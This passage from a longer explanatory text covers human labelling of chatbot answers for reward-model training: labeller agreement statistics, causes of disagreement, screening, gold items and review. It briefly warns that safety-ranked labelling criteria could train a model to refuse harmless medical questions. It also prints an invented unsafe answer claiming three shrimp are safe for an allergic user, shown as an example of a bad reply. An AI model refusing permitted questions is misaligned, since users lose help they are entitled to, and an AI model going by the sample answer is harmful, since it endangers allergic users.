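Labellers may favour an answer because of where it appears. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, the first answer won more often, by 43% to 37%. But in both datasets, answers in the favoured position also had higher individual scores, so the better answers may have appeared there more often. Developers could measure the effect of position by showing each pair in one order to some labellers and in the reverse order to others.

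The order of tasks can also affect the labels. Eckman and colleagues describe research showing that quality falls as people tire, and that a labeller's judgement can shift towards or away from the previous item. For example, a mediocre answer may look good after three terrible ones. Giving each labeller a different order doesn't remove these effects, but it stops the same items from benefiting every time.

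Labels pre-filled by software can also influence labellers. Eckman and colleagues give an example in which a table lists a company's emissions as 533, an AI reports 523, and the labeller has to say whether the AI is right. The labeller can easily click "yes" without checking the table. Pre-filling labels saves time, but labellers may approve the AI's mistakes.

### Time limits and access to tools

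Lambert notes that people may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. Showing both complete answers at the same time would keep response speed from affecting a comparison.

Some projects set a minimum time for the work. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, told participants their survey would take about 15 minutes and excluded anyone who finished in under five. The median completion time was around ten minutes. A minimum catches people who click through without reading, but not those who leave the page open while doing something else. A maximum time would control costs but discourage the fact-checking that confident answers need.

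Labellers need tools to check responses. NVIDIA encouraged its HelpSteer3 labellers to search the internet and banned them from using language models. Search can expose an invented fact, though it takes time and may lead to an unreliable page. The ban stops labellers from passing off a chatbot's preference as their own, but also from using a chatbot to find errors.

Running code can reveal faults that labellers miss when they only read it. However, missing software or too few test inputs can mislead them, and the same problems could spoil the tasks that Meta's engineers wrote.

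NVIDIA's instructions for code told labellers to consider comments and coding style as well as the standard criteria. A reward model trained only on the resulting code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding problems in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. One trained on the smaller set of science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7%. NVIDIA suspects that its emphasis on style was responsible. If so, the labellers followed the instructions, but the resulting model was better suited to judging whether code is readable than to catching bugs.

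### Rating scales and the trained model

Most of these experiments examine only the labels or the reward model. Ali and colleagues also examined the resulting language model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, many of them offensive. Participants rated how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that an answer was toxic or had various other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers.

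| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three points, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
| Five points, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five points, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five points, first rating only | −0.146 |
| Five points, unanimous items only | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the two-point scale. All the labellers used the five-point screen, and the researchers later merged their ratings into fewer categories. The experiment therefore measures what developers lose by discarding detail, but it doesn't show how people would rate with fewer options. Removing neutral ratings also left less training data.

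Data size also affects the disagreement results. People disagreed on about 85% of items, so only around 260 of the 1,761 could have been unanimous, and a model trained on so few would probably learn little in any case. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative because both reduce each item to one rating. Averaging worked considerably better, perhaps because a minority's strong objection still affects the average. These results cover only toxicity in one narrow subject area, and an AI judge did the scoring, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

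### Rewriting a vague medical task

Dsouza and Kovatchev reprint a conversation from Anthropic's dataset about someone with a shellfish allergy. The model claimed that the first level of exposure was about six shrimp, and the user concluded that three would be fine. A labeller might see these two replies, invented for this example, with the question "Which is better?"

- Answer A: "Yes. Three shrimp is well below the six that allergists consider the first level of exposure, so you can eat them safely."
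- Answer B: "I wouldn't. Even a small amount could cause a severe reaction, so please speak to an allergist before eating any."

Answer A is dangerous, but it is direct, specific and confident. A labeller who knows little about allergies might choose it for those reasons. Another might choose B only because it sounds more polite, and that label would look the same as one from a labeller who had spotted the danger.

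A better version of the task would give the criteria in order:

1. Choose the answer that is less likely to cause serious harm if the user follows it.
2. If there is no real difference in harm, choose the one with fewer important factual errors.
3. If they are equally accurate, choose the one that better answers the question.
4. If they are still equal, mark a tie. Don't use tone or length to break it.

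Before choosing between the two answers, the labeller would find the main medical claim in each, check it against a recognised health organisation or medical journal, and paste the link. The screen would have buttons for "neither is acceptable" and "I couldn't verify this". Without them, a labeller might use a tie to mean that both answers are good, that both are dangerous, or that the search failed.

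| Change | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked criteria | Labellers no longer invent their own trade-off between safety and directness | The researchers' priorities replace the labellers', and a model may learn to refuse harmless medical questions because refusing looks safest |
| Tie option | Labellers don't have to make up a preference between two equally good warnings | Some will use it to avoid hard decisions, and the usual loss can't learn from ties |
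| Source check | Labellers have a reason to doubt A's confident claim about six shrimp | Each task takes longer, and a non-expert may misread the source |

Suppose the original task takes two minutes and the new one takes six. Labelling 10,000 comparisons would then take 1,000 hours instead of about 333. If labellers also marked 20% as ties, only 8,000 comparisons would be left for training, at an average of seven and a half minutes of labelling each. Developers could save some of that time by requiring a source only when the answers disagree about a fact, but they would then miss cases where both answers make the same mistake.

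To find out whether the extra time was worth it, the developers could give each version of the task to a separate group of labellers and have allergists judge a sample of the same answers. They should include some harmless questions, such as whether a person without allergies can eat three shrimp. If labellers using the new instructions choose "speak to an allergist" for that question too, the first criterion needs rewriting.

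## How far labellers agree, and why they disagree

Two labellers given the same instructions and the same pair of answers can still choose differently. This happened in about a quarter of comparisons in OpenAI's early projects. Some of those labellers may have clicked the wrong button or misread the question, and others may have wanted different things from a chatbot. A single agreement rate can't distinguish between these causes, and it can also make labellers look more consistent than they are.

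### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one label is very common. Suppose two labellers each mark the same 100 answers as safe or harmful:

| | B says safe | B says harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A says harmful | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

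The two labellers agree on 88 answers, but they would often agree by chance because each calls 91% of answers safe. If each said "safe" at random 91% of the time, both would say "safe" on 82.8% of answers (0.91 × 0.91) and "harmful" on 0.8% (0.09 × 0.09), for a total of 83.6% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the labellers could have added to it:

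$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.880 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.27$$

The labellers' agreement exceeded chance by 4.4 percentage points, out of a possible 16.4. On a widely used scale from 1977, repeated in Scale AI's guide to these statistics, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial".

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers are harmful. When one labeller calls an answer harmful, the other agrees only three times out of nine. A program that labelled every answer safe would match either labeller 91% of the time, which is more often than they match each other.

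Kappa can mislead too. If the labellers had both said "safe" on 44 answers, both said "harmful" on 44 and disagreed on 12, agreement would again be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. This makes it hard to compare kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful material. Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If both labellers had said "harmful" on two of the 12 answers they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.27 to about 0.44.

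Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend reporting statistics that correct for chance instead of the plain agreement rate. Publishing both, along with the table of counts, is safer. The choice of statistic matters less when labellers compare two answers, if the better answer appears equally often on each side of the screen. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a chance-corrected kappa of 0.46.

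Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. In a large workforce, many people label overlapping parts of the data, and Krippendorff's alpha suits that situation because it allows any number of labellers and missing labels. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

For the 100 answers above, observed disagreement is 0.12. Expected disagreement, the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, is 0.165, so alpha is 0.27, almost the same as kappa. With rating scales, alpha can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, as weighted versions of kappa do for two labellers.

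### The limit on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the answer a labeller chose. If labellers disagree, even an ideal model can't match all of them.

Suppose each labeller picks the majority's answer with probability *p*. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both reject it, so the agreement rate *a* is:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

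An agreement rate of 73% gives a *p* of about 0.84, so a model that always predicts the majority's answer would match a single labeller about 84% of the time. A second labeller would match the first less often, 73% of the time, because both labellers sometimes depart from the majority.

OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models agreed about 70% of the time with labellers whose judgements weren't in their training data, which may be well short of what a model could achieve.

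How far short depends on the formula's assumptions. It assumes that there are only two options, that labellers choose independently, and that *p* is the same for every labeller and every comparison. The assumption about comparisons is the least realistic, because some are easy and others are nearly a toss-up. Two extreme cases with the same agreement rate have quite different limits:

| How labellers disagree | Agreement rate | Best possible match with one labeller |
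|---|---|---|
| On every comparison, 84% pick the same answer | 73% | 84% |
| They are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on 54% | 73% | 73% |

In the second case, an ideal model matches every labeller on the easy comparisons and half the labellers on the rest. If comparisons vary in any other way, the limit falls between the limits in these two cases. An agreement rate of 73% therefore puts the limit between 73% and 84%, and a developer needs several labels per comparison to narrow that range.

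The limit also applies only to a model that isn't given the labeller's identity. If 84% of labellers always preferred short answers and 16% always preferred long ones, a model given each labeller's preference could match every choice.

The formula also doesn't measure correctness, because *p* is how often labellers side with the majority, and the majority may be wrong. A reward model that detects a false claim most labellers miss will score lower as a result.

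The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) correctly predicted 72.8% of people's clear preferences between two chatbot answers, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own clear preferences. That rate may not be the limit on a model's accuracy, because someone's second choice contains as much chance variation as their first. If the formula holds for one person choosing twice, a model that knew everybody's usual choice could score anywhere from 74% to 85%.

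### Five causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, sorts its sources into the data, the task and the labellers, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Anyone running a labelling project also needs to know what would fix a disagreement, which depends on more specific causes:

| Cause | Example | If the same labeller does the item again | What might help |
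|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Clicks A but means B | Usually corrects it | A second look |
| Unclear instructions | One labeller thinks "helpful" means informative, and another thinks it means comforting | Repeats the choice | A definition |
| Missing knowledge | Can't tell which medicine dose is right | Repeats it if swayed by a confident tone, but may change it if guessing | An expert or a reliable source |
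| Differing values | Labellers disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion | Repeats the choice | A decision about whose view the model should follow |
| No settled preference | Has to score a routine greeting | May change it | A tie option, or leaving the item out |

Repeating an item can reveal slips and unsettled preferences. It can't separate a misunderstanding from a difference in values, because labellers are likely to stick to their choices in both cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make this point about the word "helpful" and suggest interviewing labellers about what they took it to mean. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes training on labellers' comparisons.)

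Developers could also rewrite the instructions and see whether the disagreement shrinks, but this test is flawed because agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, if developers add a rule that jokes about religion are unacceptable, labellers who like such jokes will probably mark them down anyway.

### What divides labellers in practice

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of disagreement using labellers' individual choices from two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four labellers. The researchers also used about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including disputed ones that NVIDIA had left out of the published data.

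Labellers count as divided on a pair of answers if they preferred different ones and at least one labeller had a strong preference. By that definition, they were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some labellers strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers drew up a list of causes by reading 100 divided pairs from each dataset, and three of them then tested the list on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The main ones, apart from refusals, were:

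| What seemed to divide the labellers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Labellers disagreed about a prompt that asked the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, and more careful labelling wouldn't show which one the user meant. Labellers also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

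Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than labelling errors. Their list of causes can't establish this because it has no category for a labeller's mistakes, and its "errors" category covers only mistakes in the chatbot's answers. Someone reading two answers afterwards might notice that one is much longer, but would have no way to tell if a tired labeller had clicked at random. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

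Their experiments with reward models provide better evidence. If all disagreements came from slips that were equally likely on any pair, no model could predict from the text which pairs would divide people. The researchers trained reward models that gave each answer an average score and a spread, so that an answer some labellers loved and others hated would get a wide spread. They then measured how often a model rated a divided pair as more divisive than one on which labellers agreed, where guessing would score 0.5.

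| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the majority's choice | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Average and spread, trained on every labeller's choice | 0.615 | 0.582 |

The new models predicted individual labellers' choices about as accurately as the ordinary ones did. Another version, which predicted how many labellers would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

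Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, which suggests that it is not all random error. But the scores are closer to chance than to perfect prediction, and some of the predictable disagreement could be error, because labellers may make more mistakes on difficult pairs.

The ordinary reward models favoured one answer almost as firmly when labellers were divided as when they agreed. Similarly, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs, compared with 73% of pairs where labellers agreed which answer was better.

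### Asking the same person twice

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Unlike most labellers, these people didn't have to guess what the user wanted, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially.

Ten of the participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

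| First choice | Chose the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People changed about a third of their choices, although switching to "about the same" apparently counted as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way even if they were all independent, and it is wider because only ten people made them. The gap between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance.

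Some people may have had good reasons to change their choices. For example, someone who wanted a quick answer on Monday might have more time on Thursday. But if people often reverse their own choices, two labellers can disagree without having different values or tastes.

Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme reversals in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One person gave the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100.

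The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person probably had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In one of those 14, the same person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. That person may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers attributed four other cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

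These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The explanations also depend on the researchers' judgement of what somebody could plausibly care about. Someone who gave a polite greeting 10 out of 100 may have had no opinion or moved the slider by accident.

The paper also reports inconsistent scores in 136 (about 20%) of 683 pairs of very similar items in PRISM. The person had scored the same answer twice in only 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, the two answers differed, so one may have deserved a higher score.

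### Reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful different requests were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent despite different wording:

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
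| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Where senior bankers studied, or what | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

For the security question, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two versions, but the average barely changed, so people must have shifted in both directions. For the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points. Hiring more people wouldn't remove that gap, because the wording shifted ratings in one direction.

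This is good evidence that wording can cause systematic as well as random error, but it comes from very few requests. Also, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater who knew about reactors might see a difference the researcher missed.

### Do inconsistent people rate harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, they grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

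$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

The more consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, so ordinary averaging makes dangerous requests look safer.

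However, the ratio does not test whether people repeat their own judgements. Suppose four requests about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates all four at 100 has no variation within the theme and so looks perfectly consistent, while someone who rates them 10, 40, 70 and 100 looks less consistent but may have read them more carefully. People who see harm almost everywhere could therefore score as more consistent without being better judges, and removing "inconsistent" people would then make the labels stricter but no more accurate.

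The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. These add up to 28, which would be 18.7% of 150 requests. If the 18.6% came from this sum, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

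Even 11% would matter to a developer training a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the analysis doesn't show which verdicts were right, and the researchers say it is unknown whether removing these people would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and similar characteristics explained little of the variation in inconsistency, so a company couldn't use a demographic questionnaire to screen them out.

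### Noise or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a correct label and that individual mistakes obscure it. They try to recover that label by combining more labels. The repeat test partly supports this approach, because a labeller who would have chosen differently three days later may not hold a minority view that needs protecting. Statistical models can also account for careless labellers and difficult items without any theory about people's values.

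Other researchers think disagreement is informative, because a minority of labellers may have a valid reason for their choice. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but a majority vote would keep only one.

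The experiment is less persuasive than the example, because random approvals could explain its main result. A stricter test has much the same weakness, since all three participants accepted at least two of the answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% if they had approved answers at random at the same overall rate.

The paper also reports that the first answer appeared dominant under majority voting, winning on 57 of the 107 prompts against 36 for the second answer, although participants approved the second slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and breaking ties in favour of the answer listed first could explain the difference.

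The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had thought about their choices. For a prompt about the use of Malay in private companies, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office practice. A vote would discard the second answer despite its support.

The best reply from those who treat disagreement as noise is that examples like these don't show how much ordinary disagreement reflects values. A developer who preserves every split vote will also preserve labellers' mistakes, and may train a model to be uncertain about questions that have a correct answer.

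The best objection to relying on averaging is that it removes errors only if they point in different directions. The errors in the reactor ratings didn't, and neither do those of labellers who share a preference for long answers. A labeller's choice can still be meaningful even if they sometimes change their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

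Kraus and Kroll try to settle the dispute by distinguishing between types of task. People counting how often "Susan" appears in a document should all get the same number, so disagreement is noise. Disagreement carries information when people decide whether a sentence is sexist, because they draw on their own experience and beliefs. Image classification falls in between, because a good definition helps but some pictures are ambiguous.

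This is a sensible rule for simple tasks, but judging a chatbot's answer often involves different kinds of question. In an answer about medicine, the dose is either right or wrong, while reasonable people may disagree about how blunt the warning should be. Developers could ask labellers about the two separately and treat disagreement about the dose as an error.

They could also measure how much disagreement is stable by checking how often labellers agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves on the same items. If labellers repeated 90% of their own choices but matched each other only 70% of the time, much of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. If both rates were 70%, there would be no sign of such differences. Zhang and colleagues measured only agreement between people, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured only how often people repeated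 their own choices.

Collecting both would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their first choice. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Labellers who share a bias can agree perfectly and still be wrong, so choosing labellers by agreement alone can favour the less accurate ones. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 out of 100 comparisons. Two labellers who always choose the longer answer will agree every time and make 40 mistakes each. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on only about 82 comparisons but make about 10 mistakes each.

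Training can also create shared habits. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) asked six pairs of researchers to write their own guidelines for scoring chatbot replies. Two of the pairs labelled 50 replies, discussed their disagreements, and repeated this with the same 50 until their average kappa reached 0.7. Their agreement fell when they moved to a new set, and they then raised it again.

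Both pairs met the target, but labellers agreed less with members of the other pair than with their own partners. Each pair had made its own rules for unclear cases. One judged a reply's information content by how specific it was, and the other by its length and correctness.

The other four pairs moved to new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's guidelines to workers on Mechanical Turk. These are the average kappas for the four sets of guidelines from those pairs:

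| Quality scored | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Human-likeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guidelines made little difference to scores for appropriateness, perhaps because people already had a similar idea of what it meant. They mattered more for human-likeness. Two pairs judged the reply without considering the prompt, so a reply that merely repeated the user's words could score highly. Two others considered the prompt and gave such a reply a low score. Workers using the same set of guidelines could therefore follow them faithfully and agree with each other, but measure something different from workers using the other set.

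Detailed rules can also produce labels that differ from those ordinary people would give. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked hard to get high agreement on violence in television programmes. Their system put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home recordings, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

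Developers need to compare labels with judgements from outside the group to discover a mistake that the labellers share. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, an earlier study of automatic summaries, in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts agreed closely among themselves, but the crowd workers' scores did not correlate with the experts'.

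## Screening labellers and finding bad work

A company with thousands of labellers can't read all their work, so it relies on a series of checks that starts before anyone begins the job. Each check misses some kinds of bad work, and labellers can learn to get round most of the checks.

### Qualification tests and trial tasks

In a qualification test, such as the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, applicants label a few items that the researchers have already judged. The test screens out people who can't do the task or haven't understood it. It doesn't show how those who pass will work after ten hours, and applicants can get the answers from a friend or a chatbot.

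Trial tasks are ordinary work that the company checks before offering a labeller more. They show whether someone can sustain the work, but people who know they are on trial may take more care than they will later.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used both stages to look for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge automatic summaries. Applicants had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. In the test, workers read explanations of six qualities, such as faithfulness to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words before judging three summaries. The trial took about an hour and had ten tasks, each with four summaries to score from 1 to 10.

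| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Took the test | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Accepted the trial | 19 |
| Finished the trial | 12 |
| Finished 30 further tasks | 8 |

The eight remaining workers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534 on the 30 further tasks. Another 276 workers, who met the basic requirements but hadn't taken the tests, reached 0.080 on the same tasks. A 99% approval rate was therefore a very poor guide to how well workers would agree on this task.

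The screening cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who finished the trial. It was cheap partly because the test paid $1, which the researchers list as $2 an hour. People who could get better-paid work would have had little reason to take the test.

Higher agreement did not clearly mean better judgement. On 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, with a margin of error from −0.61 to 0.65. The sample was too small to show whether the screening had selected accurate workers or merely similar ones.

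### Gold items

The company mixes gold items, which are tasks with known answers, into the ordinary work. They catch labellers who are guessing, have misunderstood a rule or have stopped paying attention. But somebody has to settle the answers in advance, so gold items tend to be clear cases. A labeller can get them all right and still be poor at the close comparisons that make up much of the job.

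Suppose a labeller meets 20 gold items and must get at least 16 right, a pass mark of 80%. If the labeller is right with probability *p* on each item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A labeller who is right 90% of the time fails this check 4.3% of the time. One who is right 70% of the time passes it 23.8% of the time. Changing the pass mark or the number of items changes both figures:

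| Gold items | Pass mark | 90% labeller fails | 70% labeller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4.3% | 23.8% |
| 20 | 95% | 60.8% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 80% | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The result also depends on who applies. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are right 90% of the time and the other 800 are right 70% of the time, about 191 of the first group and 190 of the second will pass the 20-item check, so about half the new workforce will be weak.

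A longer check distinguishes good labellers from weak ones more reliably but takes longer to complete. If one task in 20 is a gold item, a weak labeller will have produced 380 ordinary labels by the time they have completed 20 gold items.

Repeating the check creates the opposite problem. A labeller who is right 90% of the time and faces 20 new gold items every month has a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. A company that removes people after one failure will lose many good labellers. If it waits for two failures in a row, a good labeller has only a 0.2% chance of failing both checks in any given pair.

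Mistakes in the answer key make good labellers more likely to fail. If the key is wrong for two of the 20 items, and each item has two options, the chance of failing for a labeller who is right 90% of the time rises from 4% to 23%. Companies can look for these mistakes by checking which gold items their best labellers get wrong.

Labellers can also learn to recognise gold items, especially if they compare notes or see the same one twice. They can then take care over those and rush the rest. New gold items prevent this, but an expert has to write them.

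Some labellers do bad work on purpose. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked on models for various companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A labeller who always chose at random between two answers would pass the 20-item check only 0.6% of the time. But a labeller who is normally right 90% of the time and deliberately spoils one item in ten would still pass about 72% of the time.

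### Hidden repeats, attention checks and timing

A hidden repeat is an item the labeller has already done. It doesn't need a known answer, so it works even for matters of taste. A labeller who picks at random between two answers will match their own earlier choice only half the time.

Repeats miss any mistake that a labeller makes consistently. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass, and so will someone who always clicks the answer on the left, unless the company swaps the two answers the second time. Labellers can also remember or write down what they chose. A strict pass mark would be unfair to honest people, who repeated only 68% of their choices in the small three-day experiment.

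An attention check is an instruction buried in the task, such as "ignore the question and select the second option", that catches people who aren't reading. In the Mechanical Turk study, 62 of the 200 workers failed one, and leaving them out raised the average alpha on the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41. But another 112 workers passed the attention check and then made too many mistakes, so reading carefully was not enough. Experienced labellers know to look for the odd sentence, and software can find it too. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

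Completion times show which workers finish faster than they could have read the material. One worker who had passed both the test and the trial usually submitted scores before someone reading at 130 words a minute could have finished the article. Removing that worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454, but Zhang, Mille and colleagues had chosen that worker because of low agreement.

Timing was less useful as a general filter. When the researchers applied it to the 276 unscreened workers and also required at least three finished tasks, only 25 people remained and agreement hardly changed. Labellers can get around a minimum time by waiting before they click "submit". A minimum based on 130 words a minute may also penalise honest people, since many adults read faster than that.

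### Second review

Reviewers can find faults that automatic checks miss, such as an invented fact in a demonstration or an unstated assumption in a coding task. But they miss errors in subjects they don't know, and they may approve everything if they are tired or badly paid. Review is the check that depends most on skill, yet a labeller writing in Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data* reports that half the assigned tasks were reviews, which paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50.

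Even a fairly good reviewer will reject a lot of good work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a reviewer catches 70% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The reviewer rejects 70 bad answers and 90 good ones. The share of bad answers in the remaining data falls from 10% to 3.6%, but more than half of the rejected answers were good.

Researchers sometimes discard doubtful items instead of judging the people who labelled them. For *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students wrote criteria for comparing AI outputs, including text, images, video and audio, and then labelled which output met each criterion better. The team removed 23% of samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three labellers couldn't agree. That left 3,725 comparisons, so they must have started with about 6,000.

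The team reports an alpha of 0.701, which is inflated, like NVIDIA's agreement figures, if it leaves out the disputed samples. The labellers were co-authors of the paper, had detailed guidelines and cared about the result, but the project still removed 38% of its samples, more because of badly written criteria than because of disagreement. Better screening of labellers would not have fixed those criteria, but reviewing them before anyone compared outputs would have saved work.

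### Appeal and removal

Appeals can reveal mistakes in the checks. If ten labellers contest the same gold item, the answer key may well be wrong. Appeals don't help when labellers are afraid to complain or don't know why they failed. Appealing also takes little effort, so a labeller can contest every rejection, and the company has to pay somebody to review each one.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. It lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among workers' problems. Workers who don't know how a company scores them can't easily show that a score is wrong.

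According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Chinese platforms often pay labellers only after their work passes an assessment, whereas American crowdsourcing platforms pay on submission. Payment after approval discourages careless work, but the labellers who wrote those 90 wrongly rejected answers earn nothing under it.

Removing a labeller stops future bad work but leaves the earlier labels in the data. The company has to find those labels and either delete them or pay someone to redo them. Short projects make bad work harder to find, because few people stay long enough to build a useful record. If one task in 20 is a gold item, someone who leaves after 100 tasks has answered only five. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who took up AI training, writes in Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

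### Labellers who secretly use AI

Using a chatbot is tempting for anyone paid by the task, because it can write a fluent demonstration in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published the best-known early measurement of this practice in June 2023, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries.

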